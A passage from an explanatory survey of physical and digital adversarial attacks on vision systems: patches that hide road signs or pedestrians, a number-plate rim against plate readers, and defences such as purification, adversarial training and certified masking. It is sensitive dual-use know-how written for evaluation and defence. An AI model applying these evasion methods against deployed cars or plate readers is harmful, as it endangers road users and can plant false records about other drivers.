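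They also found that three of the cars keep signs in memory after the signs are removed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds. C1 did not retain the sign in any trial.

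The researchers call this *spatial memorisation* and suggest it is a major reason for the low success rate. When they reanalysed earlier attacks with memory taken into account, some published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model. The tests on the cars fit this explanation less well, because no attack fooled C1, which has no such memory, while two attacks succeeded on C2, which has one. Memory makes a partial success useless to an attacker who wants to hide a sign, but it cannot explain why the attacks failed on C1, where the patches may not have transferred to an unknown model.

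The test conditions probably affected the results as well. The cars drove at 5 miles an hour across the roof of a car park in bright sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took about 22 seconds, and the cars that remember signs needed to detect it for only one second. At 30 miles an hour, the same approach takes less than four seconds, which gives a car fewer chances to detect the sign. The slow drive may therefore have made the cars look safer than they are.

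The largest gap is that Wang and colleagues tested only hiding signs on the cars, not making false ones appear. They prove that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is at least as hard as making a false one appear, and they calculate that the difference in success rates can exceed 90 percentage points. The third premise of the sceptical argument therefore holds for missing signs, more strongly than Lu and colleagues expected. The same design favours an attacker who makes false signs appear, but these tests don't show by how much.

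### Patches for unknown detectors

Transfer is a problem for anyone who attacks a product, because manufacturers do not publish their models. Two papers from 2026 propose changes to how the attacker computes the patch to improve transfer.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which optimises one patch against two detectors at once and continually adjusts the weight given to each. The table gives mean average precision on a standard set of photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

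| Patch computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 60.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| YOLOv5 only (an earlier method) | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD (AdvAD) | 33.1% | 33.9% | 21.0% |

The main version of AdvAD was optimised against all of these detectors except SSD, so SSD is the only real test of transfer to an unknown model. AdvAD improved on the earlier patch by about 5 points against SSD, and including SSD in the optimisation added another 11. When Zhu and colleagues left out Faster R-CNN instead, the patch did no better against it than the earlier one. Knowing the target still helps far more than a better method of combining models. Zhu and colleagues also claim high success rates in physical scenes, but they support this with example photographs and give no counts.

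A pedestrian detector first produces many overlapping boxes for one person, then a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best and deletes the rest. These stages can compensate for one another, so an attack that only lowers confidence may leave one good box. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore design TriPatch, a patch for hiding pedestrians, by adding terms to the loss that pull the boxes away from the person and interfere with non-maximum suppression.

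They tested every pairing of eight detectors on pedestrian photographs, counting the output without a patch as 100%. Average precision with a patch never exceeded 44.3%, but transfer was very uneven. The score between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN was 1.2% in one direction and 44.3% in the other. The paper's text and table differ on which detector was the target in each case, so it is unclear which was more resistant.

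Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 attempts at each of the nine positions. They report high success rates and say the patch worked across the distances tested. But the farthest position was 1.5 metres from the camera, which they describe as long range for surveillance. The adversarial T-shirt of Hu, Huang and colleagues also worked well at short range but lost most of its effect at 7 metres. Neither AdvAD nor TriPatch has a published result on a commercial product.

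### From a missed sign to a dangerous manoeuvre

A car that fails to detect a stop sign may still stop at the junction. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines this difference between detection failures and driving failures for attacks that hide objects. Whether the car stops depends on when it fails to detect the sign, which an average over frames does not show.

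Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, needs half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / 2a = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 12 ≈ 23 metres

If a patch hides the stop sign until the car is 40 metres away, the car stops normally. If it hides the sign until 15 metres, the car has about 8 metres left to brake after it reacts, so it crosses the stop line at roughly 35 kilometres an hour. A patch that works only in the last 10 metres has no effect if the car has stored its earlier detection of the sign and begun to stop. Two patches that hide the sign in the same share of frames can therefore have different effects, depending on where on the approach those frames occur.

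The distances at which a patch works matter more than its average success rate. In Yuan and Zhang's tests with real photographs, success fell to between 20% and 25% beyond 3 metres. They used small patches in a targeted attack on a classifier, so these figures do not apply directly to hiding a road sign. Still, a demonstration at 2 metres is weak evidence that a patch would fool a car that has to decide at 25 metres.

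The effect of a successful attack also depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the sign reader only informs the driver, hiding a sign from it removes a reminder, but the driver can still see the sign. If the car adjusts its own speed to the limits it reads, an error changes how it brakes or accelerates. Other sensors help against some attacks more than others. A lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but it is much less useful for reading the text on a sign.

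When a single model controls a robot, fewer steps separate the model's error from the robot's action. The CHAI attack misdirected a small real vehicle using signs with readable text. A camera-only laboratory robot has few of the checks described in the third premise, so the result is informative about such robots but much less so about a road car with several sensors.

### Licence-plate readers

Attackers face different conditions in surveillance, where the camera is often fixed, nobody may look at the images, and a missed detection can cause harm without a physical accident.

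Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed rim that surrounds a number plate without covering it. Their target was fast-alpr, a free plate-reading program whose parameters they knew. They designed one version of the rim to prevent the program from reading the plate correctly and another to make it output a number that differed from the true one by only two characters. The materials cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all of their software.

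The researchers photographed one car with one plate from a grid of positions up to about 15 metres away, in sunlight, at dusk, and at night under dim street lamps or with a flash. The reductions in correct reads are relative to the same reader's results without the rim, and even then it often failed at long distances. If it had read 80 plates out of 100 without the rim, a 60% reduction would leave 32 correct reads.

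| Test | Fewer correct reads (disruption rim) | Chosen false number (impersonation rim) |
|---|---|---|
| Rim added to image files | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| All physical tests | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Best physical condition | 60.0% (sunlight) | 17.8% (dusk) |

The attack lost some of its strength in physical form but kept much of it. The digital and physical tests are not fully comparable, because a digitally added rim avoids the effects of real lighting. Most of the physical tests also used a larger version of the plate detector than the one the researchers had optimised against, which made the attack harder.

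With the flash, the disruption rim increased the number of correct reads by 35%. A number plate reflects light straight back to its source, so it shone brightly while the paper rim stayed dark. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim then helped the software to find the plate, after which the bright characters were easy to read. Of their tests, this is the closest to a camera that supplies its own light. They did not test infrared cameras, and they chose not to try the rim on commercial readers. They do not claim that it would work on another plate, vehicle or system. As with Weckert's shirt and the police cameras in Berlin, success against free software does not show whether the rim would work against deployed software. The researchers consider the rim legal in Texas, based on their own reading of the statutes and of rulings on plate frames.

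The rules for combining frames also apply to repeated plate readings. Suppose a reader normally reads 80% of passing plates and the rim halves this to 40%. A car that passes five such readers is still identified at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so the rim does little to help a driver avoid being tracked. Repeated readings do help an attacker who wants a chosen false number recorded. If each reading produces that number with a probability of 13.8%, five readings produce it at least once with a probability of 52%. If the number belongs to another driver, the more serious risk may be a false record about that person. Both calculations assume that the readings are independent and that the operator uses the exact model the attacker has copied.

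### What a credible claim must report

A claim that a physical attack threatens a deployed system should state:

- the product and software version tested, or the open model that stood in for it, and what the attacker knew about it;
- what counts as an attempt and as a success, with the number of attempts and the failures included;
- the result without any pattern, and with a plain or random pattern of the same size in the same place;
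- success at each distance, angle and kind of lighting, including the distances at which the system has to make its decision;
- which results come from image files, which from simulation and which from a real camera or vehicle;
- how the product combines frames and sensors, and whether the attack has to succeed once or every time;
- what the system did as a result, such as a missing symbol on a display, a wrong entry in a database or a car that failed to brake.

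## Defences against digital and physical attacks

Perturbations, fooling images and patches seldom resemble anything a camera records in ordinary use, and many defences try to exploit this. Their argument has three premises:

- Attack inputs lie outside the distribution of natural data.
- A model trained on natural data can recognise such inputs, or replace them with the nearest natural ones.
- The attacker cannot adapt to the filter.

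If all three premises hold, a filter in front of the classifier stops an attack regardless of how it was made. Papers often don't state the third premise, although it has failed repeatedly.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built such a filter from a generator G trained on unaltered images. They expected legitimate images to lie close to something G can produce, and adversarial ones to lie farther away. When an image x arrives, the defence looks for the latent code z that minimises

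‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random starting codes, because a single start may end at a poor match.

Suppose the original image has two pixels with values (0.6, 0.6), and the generator can produce only pairs of equal values. If an attacker changes the image to (0.7, 0.5), the defence replaces it with the nearest image the generator can produce, which is (0.6, 0.6), and so removes the perturbation. If the attacker changes it to (0.7, 0.7) instead, the generator can reproduce the altered image exactly, and the whole perturbation reaches the classifier.

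Samangouei and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They expected white-box attacks to be difficult because the attacker would have to backpropagate through the whole search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described an attack that avoids this by adjusting z to find an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs. An ideal search would return such an image unchanged because the generator can already produce it, so the attacker needs gradients only through the generator and the classifier.

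According to one analysis, Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy under attack if its search for a generated image close to the input worked perfectly. In practice the search is imperfect, which makes the theoretically best attack fail, and the researchers reduced the defence's accuracy to 55% on MNIST. The remaining protection therefore came partly from the search's errors, and a better search could weaken the defence. PixelDefend, another defence based on a generative model, kept 9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

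Athalye, who had also led the work on the 3D-printed turtle, and his co-authors examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that their design denied the attacker a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. If a step had no usable gradient, the researchers replaced it in the backward pass, as the straight-through estimator does for a printer. If the defence acted at random, they averaged over many runs with expectation over transformation. If gradients vanished or exploded in a long computation, they searched over a different variable, such as z. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

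They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat checking for five such signs as a sufficient test for obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are obfuscated.

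### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models model natural images better than the GANs of 2018 did. In *diffusion purification*, the defender adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. If the defender adds too little noise, some of the attack remains, but too much erases details that the classifier needs.

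This defence is random and takes many steps, which makes it hard to attack and to test. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer version, says the denoising can take several hundred steps, and its tests average each gradient over 20 random runs. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and tests only 512 images because of the computation required. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step would run the purifier 4,000 times for each image.

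Later tests have lowered the early estimates of robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one comprehensive re-evaluation found the improvements over-estimated, and that another estimated robust accuracy at 45.83%. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on one purifier that began with 64 correctly classified images. After 100 steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. An earlier attempt by the same researchers had used about 2,000 GPU hours.

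The random noise also makes the defence harder to score, because a purifier sometimes spoils an image that nobody has attacked. If this happened in 1% of runs, 63% of unattacked images would be spoiled at least once in 100 independent runs. A test that counts any failure over many runs can therefore count the purifier's own errors as successful attacks, while a test with a single run can miss a weakness.

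Simple filters protect much less well against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that read web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know the filter, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker computed visible perturbations that took the filter into account, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The test covered only 60 pages, but both drops are far larger than the uncertainty in the results.

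### Attacks that look natural

An attacker can also break the first premise by using natural-looking material. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) says that adversarial examples made by a generator may defeat defences such as Defense-GAN, because they do not depend on an explicit perturbation. Song and colleagues made their unrestricted digits with a generator, so a filter with a similar generator may reproduce them almost perfectly. A filter that replaces a dog-shaped patch with the nearest natural picture may produce another dog.

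*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tests purification against unrestricted attacks made with diffusion models. Its defence includes an extra filtering step that blocks gradients, and its white-box test computes gradients only through the diffusion part. An attacker could try to approximate the filtering step, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did against earlier defences, so the test does not establish how well the full defence resists an informed attacker.

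The second premise is also limited because unusual inputs are not always attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to recognise fooling images, it also rejected most of the recognisable pictures made with the same program. Such mistakes matter more when the system processes many inputs. A filter that rejects 1% of ordinary frames raises 18 false alarms a minute on a camera recording 30 frames a second.

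### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier and leaves the input alone. During training, the model receives attacked images with their correct labels, so it has to learn that a perturbed dog is still a dog. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a *minimax* problem:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker can cause without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimum is the lowest average of this worst loss over all choices of the parameters θ. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD on each batch and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images.

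With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one, so a day of ordinary training becomes roughly eight days. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the relative increase in computation is even larger if the robust model also needs a much larger network.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, while an ordinary network trained by Athalye and colleagues reached 95%. Athalye and colleagues also attacked the defended model and confirmed that it was robust. It kept 47% accuracy at a limit of 8 levels, close to the published result, and they found no sign of obfuscated gradients.

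Those figures are from 2017 and 2018. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which was 62.3% accurate under attack. None reached 80% on clean photographs, whereas leading undefended classifiers had reached 80% to 90% several years earlier. In their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers report standard and robust accuracy together, since a defence can raise one while lowering the other.

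Training against small pixel changes does not necessarily protect a model against a patch. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two signs by the brightness of a central symbol, which is 200 on one and 100 on the other, with the boundary at 150. A change of 4 levels, the largest allowed in training, moves 200 only to 196, so the model still classifies the sign correctly. A patch over the symbol can set the brightness to 100. Training never included so large a change, and it may have encouraged the model to rely on the symbol because small perturbations cannot move its brightness across the boundary. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues point out that training only on max-norm attacks gives limited robustness when the size of a change is measured in another way.

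Adversarial training can use patches in the inner maximisation instead, but it then has to search over positions as well as colours. The result still depends on how well that search finds the worst patch.

### Masking a patch twice

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, obtain such a proof for patches by covering parts of the image. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the masks have to be large and close enough together that at least one covers it completely, wherever it lies. The defence then works as follows:

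1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and pick out each mask that gave a different one.
3. Keep one of these dissenting masks in place, add every mask in turn as a second mask, and classify again.
4. If all the two-mask labels agree with the dissenting label, return it. If any differs, discard the dissenting label and try the next one.
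5. If no dissenting label survives, return the most common label from the first round.

Consider an image that is a strip of six pixels, with an attacker's patch two pixels wide. Three masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. Mask A covers pixels 1–3, B covers 3–5 and C covers 4–6. If the strip shows a stop sign and the patch lies on pixels 5 and 6, mask A leaves the patch visible and B leaves half of it visible, and the classifier outputs "yield" in both cases. Mask C covers the whole patch, and the classifier outputs "stop".

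"Yield" has two votes out of three, so a simple majority would give the wrong answer. In the second round, the defence keeps C and adds A, B and C in turn. The patch stays covered each time, so the classifier always outputs "stop", which the defence returns. If the attacker had made B produce a third label, such as "speed limit", the second round would have exposed it, because B and C together also cover the patch.

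This succeeds only if the classifier can still recognise the sign behind two masks. To certify an image, the defender tests every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, on a clean copy whose label is known. If all the predictions are correct, no allowed patch can change the final label. The mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, so a wrong label can never be unanimous in the first round. A wrong dissenting label is rejected in the second round, when a second mask covers the patch, while a correct dissenting label from a mask that covers the patch is always accepted.

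On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels was 62.1%, meaning that at least that share of the test images keep their correct label whatever the patch looks like and wherever the attacker puts it. The best earlier method in the comparison certified 26.0%.

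The defence used 36 masks and took about 0.67 seconds per image, roughly 20 times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. With fewer, larger masks it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Later methods balance speed, accuracy and the kind of guarantee differently. The table gives ImageNet results for one square patch. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the image, and one 16 pixels wide covers about 0.5%. PatchCURE is a successor designed for efficiency, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured it alongside their own method in *MRCert*.

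| Defence | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 2% of pixels | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels wide | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels wide | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels wide | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| MRCert | 16 pixels wide | 81.3% | 57.8% |

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim 75.5% for a 2% patch with a single round of masks. Their masks cover every possible patch position exactly k times. If the predictions disagree and some label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label.

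This rule looks vulnerable. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6, so 30 masks leave at least part of the patch visible. If an attacker changes exactly six of those 30 predictions to "yield" and leaves the rest correct, "yield" gets six votes and "stop" gets 30, yet the published rule returns "yield". *CertMask* proves that the masks cover the patch but does not rule out this way of manipulating the vote, so its figure is not yet comparable with those in the table.

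### What the certificate assumes

PatchCleanser's proof holds only if the defender has not underestimated the patch's size. Certified accuracy also falls as patches grow, even when the masks are made for the larger size. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, it fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues also tested other patch shapes and numbers of patches on 500 images. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1% of the pixels, instead of only a square, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

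Two patches are harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. Certified accuracy was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each, because the defender has to mask both patches at once and the certificate then requires correct predictions with four masks applied. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor another leading method could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues consisted of several separate rectangles, so a certificate for one small square would not have covered them.

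Road signs pose a further problem because a small symbol often determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the image. The defence certified only 1.7% of images with a small network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. With the small network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

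Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, but the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs with the defence in place fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Under an actual patch attack, the defence lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% but raised the retrained one's from 80.7% to 85.7%. They trained each network once and tested only digital patches, which they had not optimised against the defence.

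The proof also assumes that nothing changes outside the patch. However, a bright sticker can change every pixel in the frame by altering the camera's automatic exposure, and a streak from a scratched lens crosses the whole picture. The proof applies to a classifier that receives an image of the sign, so it does not guarantee that an object detector will find the sign.

Certified accuracy is measured on clean images, but a deployed system may receive images that already contain a patch, with no indication of which ones do. If a patch has changed an image's label, the PatchCleanser mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, so its prediction disagrees with those from other masks. The system then cannot certify the result, even if the defence returns the correct label. MRCert addresses this by using up to four masks. On ImageNet images that the base model misclassified because of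 a 16-pixel patch, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none.

### Checks on where the data came from

Masking and adversarial training operate on pixels, so a defender can use them against both digital and physical attacks. Other defences work only if the attacker acts at a particular point.

The receiver can defend against injected data by requiring proof that a file came from a real camera. The camera computes a short digest of each picture and signs it with a secret key, and the receiver checks that the signature matches both the camera and the picture. Changing one pixel by one level changes the digest, so the check rejects a picture with faint noise added as reliably as it rejects a deepfake. The bank that films its customers could use this to reject video from a virtual camera, and a carmaker could use it to detect frames altered between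 the camera and the computer.

Signing pictures in the camera protects almost completely against later digital edits as long as the key stays secret. It does not protect against physical attacks, because the camera will also sign a picture of a printed patch, a mask or a phone screen. An intruder who has altered the camera's software can edit a picture before the camera signs it. Resizing and compression also break the signature unless trusted software signs the new version, and a public website that required signatures would have to reject most of the pictures people upload.

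### A second sensor, and consistency over time

Against objects in the scene, a defender can compare the camera with a sensor that works differently. The benefit depends on how the system combines them. Suppose an attack on the camera hides a real object, or creates a false one, in 90% of cases. Suppose also that the lidar, which nobody has attacked, misses a real object 5% of the time and reports a false one in the same place 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the results are:

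| Rule for reporting an object | Real object missed | False object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Both must agree | 90.5% | 0.9% |

Each rule stops one attack but leaves the system vulnerable to the other. An attacker can also target both sensors, as in the 2026 simulation that combined infrared light with false lidar signals.

A system can also check whether one sensor's data are physically possible. Sun and colleagues stopped most fake lidar vehicles by checking whether each detected vehicle blocked the laser as a solid object would. A real object with a crafted shape would pass this check because it does block the laser.

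Checking for consistency over time involves the same trade-off as choosing between the sensor rules. If a car remembers the signs it has detected, attackers will find it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a false one. A system that instead waits for several consistent frames rejects a brief flash of projected light, but it also reacts more slowly to a real pedestrian.

If a scratched camera lens produces a streak that shifts the estimated distance in the same way for many frames, waiting for more frames does not help. A second sensor such as a lidar does, because the scratch does not affect its measurements.
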